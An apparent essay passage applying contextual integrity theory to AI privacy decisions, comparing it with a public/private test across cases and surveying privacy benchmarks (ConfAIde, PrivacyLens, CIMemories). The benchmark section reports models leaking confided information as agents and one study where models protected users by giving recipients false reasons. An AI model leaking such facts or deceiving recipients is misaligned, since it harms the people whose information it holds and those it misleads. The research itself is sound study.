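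*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that each sphere of social life has its own rules for distributing goods. Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2010) sets out the full theory. A context is a part of social life, such as healthcare, education or friendship, with its own roles, activities, norms and purposes. It isn't defined by location, so two friends who gossip in a hospital canteen are still in the context of friendship, and a post on an open website may still belong to a conversation among gardeners.

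### The five features of a flow

Suppose Marta Lind's family doctor sends the result of her heart test to the cardiologist who is treating her, and both keep it confidential. Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five features. In this example, changing any one of them would break the norms of healthcare.

| Feature | Original flow | A change that breaks the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Lind | Lind's sister, who is not the cardiologist's patient |
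| Sender | Lind's family doctor | A cleaner who saw the result on a desk |
| Recipient | Lind's cardiologist | Lind's employer |
| Type of information | A heart test result | Notes from Lind's psychotherapy |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | With permission to pass it on to anyone |

When the employer receives the result, the fact, the person it concerns and the doctor who shares it are all the same. Anyone who looked only at how sensitive the information is would miss the change in recipient.

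The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes from one party to another. Consent is the best-known of many such conditions. A tax authority can compel people to report their income, friends tell each other secrets in return for secrets, and the police may need a warrant. Consent is therefore neither always necessary nor always enough. A security camera in a public square changes a transmission principle even if it records only what passersby could see, because people in a square can normally see who is looking at them but can't see who is watching through the camera.

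Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, cites evidence that people think in these terms. US privacy rules for health and financial data specify all five features. In surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin, people's judgments depended on all five, and they interpreted a description in different ways if it left some out.

The list may still be incomplete. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add how the recipient uses the information, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Without it, we can distinguish the student who asks for Lind's office hours from the man she has blocked only by their roles. That works in this case, but not if a colleague in good standing wants the hours for a bad purpose.

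### Judging a new flow

The 2010 book sets out a procedure in nine steps. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, give a shorter version:

1. Identify the context and describe the new flow by its five features.
2. Find the settled norms for such flows in that context.
3. Compare the flow with the norms. It may conform to them, breach them, or fall into a gap that no norm covers.
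4. After a breach or a gap, evaluate the flow. Consider who gains and who loses, then wider values such as justice and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the context.

Suppose a clinic wants to tell employers which job applicants have a serious illness. This would breach medical confidentiality, so it needs evaluation. Applicants would lose jobs and employers would gain healthier staff, and weighing only these interests might never settle the debate. But the reports could also undermine the purposes of healthcare. Patients who feared them might lie to their doctors or stay away, which would endanger their own health and that of anyone they might infect.

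Doctors also depart from strict confidentiality when they report certain infectious diseases to public health officials, sometimes against the patient's wishes. Nissenbaum accepts this because containing disease is one purpose of healthcare. Contextual integrity therefore doesn't always favor the person the information is about.

A practice that breaches settled norms is presumed wrong unless someone shows that it is morally better than the old one. Nissenbaum calls such a breach a "prima facie" violation. She gives settled norms this advantage because they usually reflect a compromise among many interests that a newcomer may not have considered. A developer therefore can't condemn a chatbot's answer just because no one could have given it ten years ago.

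### Norms in formal logic

Some norms are precise enough for a computer to check. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Adam Barth, Nissenbaum and colleagues expressed such norms in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true now, earlier or later.

Nissenbaum attributes to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a rule that a provider may give patients their psychotherapy notes only after their psychiatrist has approved it. In simplified form, one could write the rule as

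provider(a) ∧ patient(b) ∧ send(a, b, m) ∧ notes(m, b) → Once ∃c [psychiatrist(c, b) ∧ send(c, a, approval)]

Here, ∧ means "and", the arrow means "requires that", and "Once ∃c" means that at some earlier time there was a person c for whom the part in brackets was true. The formula means that if provider a sends patient b a message m containing b's therapy notes, b's psychiatrist must already have sent an approval to a. It contains all five features, with the provider as the sender, the patient as both subject and recipient, the notes as the type of information, and the prior approval as the transmission principle.

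Barth and colleagues distinguish norms that permit a flow from norms that restrict one. A flow is acceptable if at least one norm permits it and it satisfies every restrictive norm. This is stricter than the procedure in the glossary, because a flow that no norm covers fails automatically instead of being evaluated.

A hospital can use such rules because its software records who is a psychiatrist and which files contain therapy notes. But the logic doesn't show whether a rule is good, and it is of little use in a program that has no record of people's roles.

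### Objections and replies

A theory that begins with existing norms may protect bad ones, such as a custom of doctors discussing a married woman's illness with her husband. Nissenbaum calls the basic version of her theory "inherently conservative" and acknowledges the criticism that practices often become settled because they suit powerful people. She replies that an honest evaluation can expose unjust conventions as well as unjust innovations.

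This reply only works if someone carries out the evaluation. In the glossary's procedure, the analysis ends when a flow conforms to the norms, so the doctors in that town would pass. But Nissenbaum's own definition of privacy refers to "legitimate" norms. An evaluator following that definition would have to examine a suspect norm even when nobody has broken it.

Norms can also shift gradually. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis argues that companies could exploit this in court by changing their practices in small steps, each close to what people already accept. He also expects a judge's mistake to have a more lasting effect when it allows a practice than when it forbids one. A company can slightly alter a forbidden practice and try again, but people get used to an allowed one, and their new expectations become the standard for the next case. Similarly, if chatbots compiled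 profiles of private individuals on request for several years, fewer people might find such profiles surprising.

Nissenbaum anticipated part of this problem in 1998, when she wrote that some norms must protect something more than convention. She cited the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that people need to control who knows what about them to have different kinds of relationships. Someone who tells a friend but not a colleague about a divorce is partly deciding how close to be to each. People would still need that control after they got used to instant profiles. This gives critics grounds to object to the new norm, but Diamantis may be right that few people would notice a slow change in time to resist it.

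Even well-meaning evaluators may disagree about what the norms are. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, gives the example of American libraries after September 11, 2001. Librarians' professional code required them to keep what people read strictly confidential, while the USA Patriot Act gave the government access to borrowing records. An evaluator could treat either one as the prevailing norm and reach opposite conclusions about the same practice. Evaluators can disagree just as much about the purposes of a context. Nissenbaum describes American healthcare as a system for relieving suffering and curing disease, but Prégent points out that someone else could describe it as a market that values speed and efficiency. Diamantis adds that the theory does not rank values such as freedom, security and wealth, so the side with better lawyers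 will often win.

Surveys by Martin and Nissenbaum suggest that some of these disagreements disappear once people describe a flow completely. Others remain, but rival theories have the same difficulty. Someone who defines privacy as secrecy or personal control still has to make a value judgment about when it should give way to other interests. Diamantis concedes that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available. The public/private test is more predictable, but it would permit sharing Lind's office hours with the man she has blocked.

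The choice of context can decide a case before the norms are examined. Nissenbaum compared web search with a visit to a library and concluded that search histories should be confidential. Google might answer that its users are customers of a business funded by advertising. Prégent notes that newspapers and the Yellow Pages are also public sources of knowledge, and their norms favor openness. The library comparison can also justify less privacy. Diamantis had to show his driver's license when he took his son to get a library card, so by analogy Google could demand identification before every search.

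Prégent also has a more basic objection to such comparisons. Under Nissenbaum's theory, norms have authority because they developed in a particular context and serve its purposes, so it is unclear why library norms should have any authority over search engines.

According to Nissenbaum's 2019 article, an evaluator who finds no good precedent can still describe the new flow by its five features and directly assess the interests, values and purposes at stake. Prégent replies that an evaluator who picks a convenient precedent will find no breach and never reach that assessment. She also argues that some technologies change a context so deeply that its old values no longer apply, and that an evaluation is then possible only in retrospect.

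The second argument seems too strong for chatbots. Chatbots have changed how people look for medical advice, but patients still need to be able to speak frankly to their doctors, and that is reason enough to object to a model that reveals someone's diagnosis. The argument is more convincing where people have not yet agreed on what an activity is for, as may be the case with chatbot conversations.

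### What training does to context

Lind wrote her post about tomato blight fifteen years ago as a gardener writing to other gardeners, who would use it to look after their plants. A model that trains on the post may learn to associate her nickname with her town, but it usually keeps no reliable record of where the association came from or on what terms she shared it. If the model later outputs the town, an evaluator can identify the type of information and perhaps the subject, but not the original sender or the transmission principle.

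Live search preserves more of this context. An assistant that reads the forum page can see that the forum is about gardening, the posts are old and the author used a nickname. A developer who fine-tunes a model on hospital records also knows which context they came from and can limit who uses the model. The loss is greatest in pretraining, where the developer mixes text from millions of websites.

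Nissenbaum's 2019 article describes a related problem with "data primitives", such as the electrical pulse from a mouse click. People have no norms about the pulse itself, but they do have norms about someone's search for information on syphilis, which the pulse may represent. A model's weights are similar, since nobody has expectations about a single number among billions. Under contextual integrity, what the model reveals and to whom therefore matters more than whether the weights themselves count as personal data, the question that has divided European regulators. Nissenbaum also mentions a project to add the origin of data to the theory, because the type of information may no longer be enough to determine which norms apply. However, pretraining discards most information about origin.

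The theory also covers facts that a model infers. Nissenbaum rejects the assumption, often made by companies, that obtaining data legitimately lets them do as they like with any conclusion they draw from it. Shoppers accept that the retailer Target knows what they buy, but many were shocked that it could infer pregnancies from their purchases. The norms for information about a pregnancy still apply when it is inferred from shopping data. Similarly, if a model inferred from Lind's posts that she had a chronic illness, the norms for health information would apply, even though she had only written about which garden tools were easy on her hands.

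In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), Brown and colleagues argue that automatic methods can't reliably protect privacy in ordinary language, because whether a sentence reveals a secret depends on who is speaking to whom. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use, so that the model doesn't have to reconstruct a context it never saw. However, a rule based on the author's intention would not protect people whom others write about, since a blogger may intend a post about a neighbor's divorce to be public. It would also exclude much harmless text, including most of the information about tomatoes on Lind's forum.

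The loss of context may also affect what people write. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023), in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, argue that people decide what to share partly by how well they can protect it from reuse elsewhere. If gardeners expected a chatbot to repeat their posts to employers and former partners, they might stop mentioning their health or their travel plans, and the forum would be less useful to everyone. This resembles Nissenbaum's argument about patients, although frank conversation matters less to gardening than to medicine.

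General-purpose chatbots add a difficulty because they belong to no single context. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers used to build each system for one purpose and could choose privacy rules to suit it. The same chatbot now corrects grammar, explains contracts and discusses symptoms, which encourages developers to apply one set of rules to everything. The researchers examined 31 papers on protecting what users type into chatbots, and more than three quarters proposed a method for all uses. All 11 publicly available tools they found were also designed for all uses.

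Ganesh and colleagues studied users' prompts and excluded the extraction of training data, but the same difficulty arises there. A hospital's assistant can treat its users as staff with a duty of confidentiality. A general chatbot might receive the same question from a nurse, a novelist or a jealous husband. Ganesh and colleagues recommend separate products for sensitive areas and cite ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare as examples. Separation makes the context clearer, but someone with bad motives could still use a health app.

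Ganesh and colleagues call contextual integrity "a distant ideal" for language models. They draw on Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), who argue that researchers often adopt the theory's vocabulary while neglecting its principles. Many methods enforce a fixed set of rules taken from laws, surveys or the researchers' own judgment. Others simply remove items on a list of sensitive information, which privaci.info's *CI Washing Bingo* lists as a misuse of the theory because protecting "private" data covers only one of the five features. A model that always refuses to discuss diagnoses would also refuse to help a doctor write a referral letter.

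The recipient is often the hardest feature to establish. A chatbot usually has only the user's account of who they are, and it can't determine who will see the answer next. A developer can still apply the theory by treating the recipient as anyone who might ask. It is then acceptable to share Lind's office phone number, which the university published for strangers to use, but not her test results. Anything the user reveals can change this assessment. A threat is a strong reason to refuse, since few people would invent one, while a claim to be Lind's doctor is a much weaker reason to disclose, because anyone can type it.

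## Five requests judged by both standards

The public/private test and contextual integrity often give the same answer, so a useful comparison has to include requests where they might differ. Suppose five users each make one request to an AI model: a mayor's phone number, a profile of Marta Lind, a picture of someone taken from their public Instagram account, a satirical picture of a politician, and a text in the style of a living blogger. The table describes each request by the five features of contextual integrity.

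| Request | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's number | The mayor | The assistant, repeating a web page | Anyone who asks | A phone number | Office: for the public to use. Personal: for people the mayor chose |
| Profile | Lind | The assistant, combining many pages | A stranger | Her identity, town, age and habits | On request, without her knowledge |
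| Instagram picture | The account holder | The company that runs Instagram | Any user, and whoever sees the picture | A face, placed in a new scene | Without notice, unless the person has opted out |
| Satirical picture | The politician | The user, with the model's help | The public | A well-known face in an invented scene | As open ridicule, without permission |
| Imitated style | The blogger | The assistant | The user and any later readers | Habits of writing | As open imitation, without permission |

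The list omits sexualized edits of real people's photographs because they don't help in choosing between the standards. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by undressing women, and in some cases children, in photographs that users of the social network X had sent it. The serious harm such pictures do is reason enough to refuse to make them, whether the original photograph was public or private.

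### A mayor's two phone numbers

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, includes this case (OpenAI, 2025). A user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address, and the model should give the contact details of the mayor's office. When the user then asks for the mayor's personal cell phone number, the model should decline and offer to help through official channels.

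The rule behind this example bars models from giving out private or sensitive information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". What counts as private depends partly on context. Neither users nor the companies that build products on OpenAI's models can switch the rule off.

If the personal number isn't online, the public/private test leads to the same two answers. But suppose the mayor applied for permission to extend her house, and the city published the application with her cell phone number on it. The test would let a model repeat the number, and an exception for leaked data would not change that, because the city published the form lawfully. Under contextual integrity, the model should not repeat it, because the mayor gave her number to planning officials so they could call her about the extension. Passing it to angry residents would change both the recipient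 and the terms on which she shared it.

A ban on giving out personal numbers would be too strict, though. If the mayor prints her cell phone number on campaign leaflets and invites voters to call, a model that repeats it is doing what she wanted. OpenAI's example seems to rule this out, since the model declines by saying it can't provide personal phone numbers. But in another example from the same document, a user asks for real estate agents in Plano, Texas, and the model should list some with their contact details. Many of these agents probably use their own cell phones for work, but they publish the numbers so clients will call.

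The public/private test can also be too strict. In another example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI wants the model to comply because reformatting content the user already has adds little risk. The directory isn't public, so the test, taken literally, would require the model to refuse. The test could exempt anything the user supplies, but it would then take the recipient into account, as contextual integrity does.

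OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, most recently on October 29, 2026. Its release notes, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, list new guidance on memory, personalization and oversight but no change to the privacy rule, so the rule has probably changed little. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two versions and notes that the new one puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" when explaining the purpose of its strictest rules.

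Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the new version also uses the term "contextual integrity". In its example, a woman who told the model in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. The public/private test would also keep the pregnancy out of the message, but it would stop the model from discussing the pregnancy with the woman too. This part of the Model Spec deals with what a model remembers about its users. For information about other people, OpenAI still relies on the older rule, which combines a list of private things, such as home addresses, with a consideration of context.

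Other developers' published rules are less specific about requests like the one for the mayor's number. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes individual privacy among many values the model should weigh. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's preference for rules. Anthropic's usage policy for customers is closer to the public/private test because it forbids them to collect "non-public" contact details without permission. Google's policy for users prohibits using personal data without legally required consent. None of these documents specifies what a model should do with a personal number on a lawfully published form.

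### A profile of a private person

Someone gives an assistant with live search the name Marta Lind and asks for everything it can find. Her staff page and her old forum posts are both public, so the public/private test allows the assistant to connect them. Under contextual integrity, the recipient changes from a few dozen gardeners to a stranger, and the information is no longer shared under a nickname. The type of information also changes, because the finished profile reveals who wrote the posts, which none of them does on its own.

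An assistant that follows contextual integrity would still share the contact details on her staff page, but it would not connect her with the nickname or work out where she lives.

An example in OpenAI's Model Spec points to the same conclusion. A user who says he wants to propose a business partnership asks for the home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company called Acme. In a sample answer that OpenAI labels unacceptable, the model plans to gather employees' names from professional networks, guess their email addresses and look up their homes in public property records. Most of that plan relies on public sources, but the model goes on to look for social security numbers, so the example doesn't clearly show whether OpenAI objects to combining public facts.

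Contextual integrity is less helpful when the person asking has a good reason. Lind might want to know what a stranger could find out about her. Information flowing from Lind's posts back to her harms nobody, but anyone can claim to be Lind. The assistant can avoid the problem by explaining how people find and delete their old posts, without making the connection itself.

In a harder case, a woman has arranged to meet a man from a dating app and wants to know whether he has a history of violence. Many people look up a date's name beforehand, but no settled norm covers having an AI agent read everything the man has ever posted. The procedure from the glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider therefore doesn't settle the case, and the developer has to weigh the woman's safety against the man's privacy. A reasonable compromise would be to check public court records for violent offenses and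 leave out his address, finances and pseudonyms. Another developer might include more or less, and the theory would not prove either of them wrong. The public/private test does give a definite answer, which is to hand over everything public, whoever is asking.

### Pictures made from public Instagram accounts

On July 7, 2026, Meta released an image model, Muse Image. Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, could tag any adult's public Instagram account and have the model put that person in a new picture. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, Meta did not notify people when someone generated a picture of them. The feature was on by default, so people who didn't want to appear in these pictures had to opt out.

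The consumer group Public Citizen called this an "egregious invasion" of privacy. SAG-AFTRA, the largest US actors' union, advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. The talent agency CAA said nobody should use a person's name, image, voice or creative work without clear, documented consent. Meta replied that the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Axios the company was considering its next steps. On July 10, three days after the launch, Meta withdrew the feature.

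Muse Image is a rare case of a large company applying a rule very close to the public/private test to people's faces. Any user could have a picture made from an adult's account, but only if the account was public. The reaction shows that many people did not accept this rule as fair. But public anger doesn't prove that a practice is wrong, so the feature still needs to be evaluated.

People who keep a public account expect others to look at their photographs, comment on them and perhaps share them. They can see most of this activity and can delete a photograph they regret. With Muse Image, Meta let other users make images of these people doing things they had never done, and the people shown had no way of knowing. The opt-out did little to fix this, because someone who had never heard of the feature had not agreed to it by leaving a setting alone.

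Meta's protections addressed only what a picture showed. A picture of Lind with her arms around a man she has never met could cause her a lot of trouble at home, but it contains nothing violent or sexual for a filter to block.

Withdrawing the feature offers little protection against someone determined to make a fake, because they can save a photograph from a public account and upload it to another company's image model. However, a service that receives an upload usually has no way to reach the person in it, while Meta knew whose account each user had tagged and could have messaged that person and waited for them to agree. Friends who wanted silly pictures of each other would have lost almost nothing, and everyone else would have kept control. Contextual integrity therefore supports an opt-in version of the feature, with a notice for each picture.

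It doesn't support CAA's broader demand. If every use of a person's image required documented consent, a politician could forbid any picture that made fun of him.

### A satirical picture of a politician

A user asks for a cartoon of the finance minister as a pirate, burying the nation's taxes on a desert island. Both standards allow it, though the public/private test is easier to apply here. The minister's face is public, and ridicule of powerful people has been part of politics for centuries. Such ridicule could hardly work as criticism if its targets had to give permission.

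Now suppose the user asks for a realistic photograph of the minister accepting an envelope full of cash. The public/private test is ambiguous here, and neither reading distinguishes the fake photograph from the cartoon. If only the face counts as information, the test permits both pictures because the face is public. If the scene counts too, the test forbids both, because no public source shows the minister taking a bribe or burying treasure.

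Some people will believe the realistic picture. A developer can take this into account under contextual integrity, because people treat a realistic news picture as a record of something that happened, while nobody treats a cartoon that way. A label might help, but the user can crop it out, and the picture will soon reach people who never saw the original post. The safest course is to refuse the realistic version and offer a drawing.

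This assumes that contextual integrity applies to invented pictures at all.

### Does an invented picture transmit information?

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is about flows of information. A picture of Lind on a beach she has never visited doesn't reveal where she has been. If no information about her passes from a sender to a recipient, the theory doesn't apply to the picture, even though she may find it deeply upsetting. This is probably the most serious objection to using the theory as a general standard for what models should refuse.

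One reply is that a face is itself information. Someone who sees the picture learns what Lind looks like and could recognize her at the bus stop. The model also usually gets her face from photographs that she or a friend shared for another purpose. This reply works well for Muse Image, where Meta used photographs from one setting in another.

It works badly for the finance minister, since everyone already knows what he looks like. Even in Lind's case it misses part of the problem. An accurate passport photograph would reveal her face just as well as the beach picture, but she might object far more to the beach picture because of what it shows her doing. If a model that has never learned her face invents one, and the user posts the result as a photograph of Marta Lind, she would still have reason to complain, even though the picture doesn't reveal what she looks like.

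A better reply for these cases is that people often take a realistic picture as evidence. Viewers may believe that the minister took a bribe or that Lind went to the beach with a stranger, and a false belief about a person can spread and do damage just as a true one can. European data protection law already covers false statements about people, as in noyb's complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. If false information counts as information, a developer applying contextual integrity can ask whether the sender had any grounds for passing it on. This explains the difference between the realistic photograph and the cartoon, but it adds little to an ordinary rule against deceiving people, which a developer could adopt without a theory of privacy.

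Neither reply covers a picture that shows a well-known face and deceives nobody. Suppose a bank advertises its mortgages with a generated picture of a famous actor and prints "AI-generated, not an endorsement" underneath. Viewers learn nothing new about him and aren't misled. He can still object that the bank is using his face to make money without asking or paying him.

Contextual integrity might cover this case if the theory included how a recipient uses information, as Anupam Datta suggests, since the actor objects to the bank's use of the face. The norms would then have to come from advertising and entertainment, where performers expect payment and a say in what they promote. The dispute is about who may profit from a face, though someone could call this a privacy norm. It seems more accurate to accept that contextual integrity covers the photographs that go into a model and the false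 beliefs its pictures create, and that some objectionable pictures involve neither.

### A right over one's likeness

Some lawmakers want to give people a legal right over their likeness. The actor would then only have to show that the picture was recognizably him and that he had not agreed to it, whether or not it contained any information.

In the United States, the NO FAKES Act would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. It would also require online platforms to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026), but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30 (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz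 torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Its sponsors can try again, but the bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

A likeness right needs exceptions, or the finance minister could use it against the pirate cartoon. The 2025 version of the bill exempted satire, parody and news reporting, among other uses. Applying those exemptions still requires judging context, because whether a picture is satire depends on who made it, who will see it and how they will understand it.

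Platforms might also make that judgment very cautiously. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) describes liability of up to $750,000 per work and a duty to monitor AI-generated likenesses as well as remove them on request. If a platform thought there was a 1% chance of having to pay the full amount over a cartoon, its expected loss from hosting it would be $7,500, far more than the cartoon could earn, while deleting it would lose the platform almost nothing, even if the cartoon was lawful.

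The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has been US law since May 2025, is much narrower. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law would cover the most explicit pictures of the kind Grok produced, but not the picture of Lind on the beach or the bank's advertisement.

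In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law so that anyone, famous or not, could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, with an exception for parody and satire. The government intended the change to take effect on March 31, 2026.

A likeness right suits the actor better than Lind. He has agents and lawyers who look for unauthorized pictures, and his permission is worth money. She may never find out that a picture of her exists. People can also sell such a right, and a young performer might sign away too much of it in a first contract. A rule that the service must ask her before generating the picture would help Lind more. That is close to what contextual integrity would have required of Meta.

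### A text in the style of a living blogger

These laws and proposals cover faces, bodies and voices. They would not help a blogger who has reviewed restaurants for ten years if a user asked a model to review a new noodle bar in her style.

Her posts are public, so the public/private test permits the imitation. The test was never meant to protect authors, so it would also permit the model to copy a whole post, which copyright law may forbid. OpenAI's Model Spec deals with copying in a separate rule on creators' rights. In that rule's examples, neither of which is about style, the model declines to print the full lyrics of a song and to get around a newspaper's paywall.

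Contextual integrity also permits an open imitation. Writers learn by copying one another's habits, so someone who publishes restaurant reviews can expect readers to pick up a few of hers. The flow becomes inappropriate if the user posts the noodle bar review under the reviewer's name, because readers would believe she had eaten there and liked it. Here again, an ordinary rule against impersonation would work just as well.

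The blogger may be more worried about her income. A restaurant guide might stop buying her reviews if a fine-tuned model could imitate her as cheaply as in the experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon. Whether she deserves protection from this is a question of fair competition. Contextual integrity doesn't help answer it, because the guide's readers don't learn anything about her.

Style does become personal information when it identifies someone. Suppose the same blogger also writes an anonymous blog about her divorce, and a user asks the model whether the two blogs have the same author. Both are public, so the public/private test allows the model to compare them and name her. Contextual integrity gives a clear reason to refuse, because she shared the story on the condition that readers would not know it was hers.

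The verdicts in the table below assume that the user has revealed nothing beyond the request. If a small change to a request would change the verdict, the changed version has its own row.

| Request | Public/private test | Contextual integrity | More useful standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office number | Give it | Give it | Either; the simpler test is quicker |
| Mayor's personal number | Give it if it is lawfully online | Refuse, unless the mayor published it for voters | Contextual integrity |
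| Profile linking Lind to her nickname | Compile it | Refuse | Contextual integrity |
| Background check before a date | Report everything public | No clear answer | Neither; the developer has to weigh safety against privacy |
| Picture from a public Instagram account | Make it | Make it only if the person has agreed | Contextual integrity |
| Cartoon of a politician | Make it, if only the face counts as information | Make it | Either; the simpler test is quicker |
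| Realistic photograph of an invented bribe | No clear answer | Refuse | Contextual integrity, though a rule against deception does as well |
| Labeled advertisement with an actor's face | No clear answer | No clear answer | Neither; a right over one's likeness would cover it |
| Review in a blogger's style | Write it | Write it, but not under her name | Either; neither settles whether the competition is fair |
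| Naming the author of an anonymous blog | Name her | Refuse | Contextual integrity |

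## Whether models can be made to follow the standard

A developer can train a model to judge whether each request meets contextual integrity, or can limit what the model learns and outputs so that less depends on its judgment. Models still make many mistakes in these judgments, and most of the limits apply equally to suitable and unsuitable recipients.

### Testing a model's judgment

To test a model's judgment, researchers usually describe a situation by features such as the recipient and the type of information. They give the model private information and a task, such as writing an email, then check whether the result reveals anything the recipient should not learn.

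*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, an early benchmark of this kind with four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a model only rates how sensitive people consider information such as a social security number. At the hardest, it summarizes a meeting whose participants discussed a colleague's secret before that colleague joined. GPT-4's judgments correlated with people's at 0.8 on the first level but only 0.1 on the third, which uses stories about confided secrets. In the meeting tasks, GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, despite instructions to preserve privacy. There were only 20 meetings, so these percentages are rough.

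Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, compared models' answers to questions about privacy with their behavior as agents. They collected 493 inappropriate flows of information, each described by the five features of contextual integrity, and had GPT-4 expand them into stories and simulated records of an agent's work. In one case, the agent has seen that John is talking to other companies about a new job, and the tested model must write an email to his manager for him. GPT-4 usually recognized such sharing as unacceptable when asked directly. But when the models had to act, GPT-4 leaked the information in 25.68% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.69%, even with instructions that emphasized privacy. The researchers designed the cases to make leaks likely, so an assistant in everyday use probably leaks less often.

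*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark that tests assistants that remember facts about their users. It uses 10 invented people, with an average of 147 personal facts each, and has models write messages to recipients such as doctors, landlords and financial advisers. For example, a user's high blood pressure belongs in a message to the doctor but not in one to the financial adviser. The benchmark measures the violation rate, which is the share of facts that a model reveals at least once where it shouldn't, and completeness, which is the share of necessary facts that it includes.

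Small risks add up under this measure, as they do in repeated extraction attempts. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% when the model did each task five times.

With five attempts per task, GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 14.8%, but included only 44% of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B included 58% and had a violation rate of 69.1%. The researchers present this as a trade-off between privacy and usefulness, but GPT-5 included almost as many necessary facts as Qwen-3 with just over a third of the violation rate, so a model can improve privacy without losing much usefulness. Telling models to be careful about privacy did not help much, because they then tended to share everything or nothing. They could usually tell that a financial adviser needs financial information, but not which details.

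*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examined information about several people at once, such as the group photographs that Marta Lind's friend posted. The researchers used a language model to turn flows from PrivacyLens into 97 scenarios and asked eight open models nine questions about each. Six of the models scored above 90% at recognizing that the information belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74% at naming the people affected besides the main subject.

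The first of these results is weaker than it looks because the correct answer was "yes" in every scenario, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Sharing was also always inappropriate, so a model that objected to everything would have got a perfect score on that question. The two largest Qwen models gave the right verdict in 91% to 96% of cases but correctly identified the other people affected in only 61% to 73%. They may have learned that sharing is usually the wrong answer to a question about privacy. The researchers tested the models' answers, not their actions, and people checked only a sample of the scenarios.

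Tests that end after one message can also make models look safer than they are. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer messages on a user's behalf in 792 scenarios, then simulated a recipient who asked two ordinary follow-up questions. Another model tried to work out the user's private details from the conversation. The follow-up questions raised the share of details it got exactly right by 6.2 percentage points when the tested models had no special instructions. The increase was 11.8 points when they were told to answer vaguely, probably because vague answers narrowed down the possibilities and invited more questions.

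The assistant achieved the best overall balance between privacy and usefulness when it gave a false but plausible reason, such as a dental appointment instead of a job interview. This protects the user by deceiving the recipient, which a developer may consider worse than a vague answer. The study included models from 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the problem is not limited to older models.

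### Whose norms the tests use

A high score on one of these benchmarks means a model agrees with the people who decided the correct answers. ConfAIde's easier levels draw on surveys of people's privacy expectations by Martin and Nissenbaum. PrivacyLens takes its norms from 15 US privacy regulations, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from paid participants. At least two of three annotators had to agree that a case was sensitive. A model could therefore score well and still misjudge what people in Norway or Japan expect.

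CIMemories used GPT-5 to create its answer key. GPT-5 labeled each fact from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from those who guard their privacy closely to those who hardly care about it. The researchers sampled ten labels for each viewpoint and kept only the facts on which all the labels agreed. This restricts the test to clear violations, but it also means that GPT-5 was scored against its own labels, which may partly explain why its violation rate was lower than Qwen-3's.

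*PrivacyAlign* (2026) relies on people instead. Its dataset contains 3,516 detailed annotations, made by 599 people, of cases where current models leak private information. Automated judges became more reliable when given these annotations and the annotators' reasons. But people disagree about privacy, and averaging their answers doesn't make the majority's norm a good one.

The benchmarks generally test models only on cases where the norms are settled. CIMemories, for example, would probably exclude the background check before a date because the three viewpoints would disagree about it. Developers can therefore learn little from good scores about how a model would handle unsettled cases, where they most need guidance.

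Most of these tests also concern secrets that someone gives to an assistant, not facts a model learned in training. Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues explicitly chose to study models in use rather than training data. In their test meetings, the transcript shows who told the secret to whom and on what terms. A model that recalls Lind's town from its training usually has no such record. Its judgment is likely to be worse without one, but these benchmarks don't measure how much worse.

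### Training models to reason about norms

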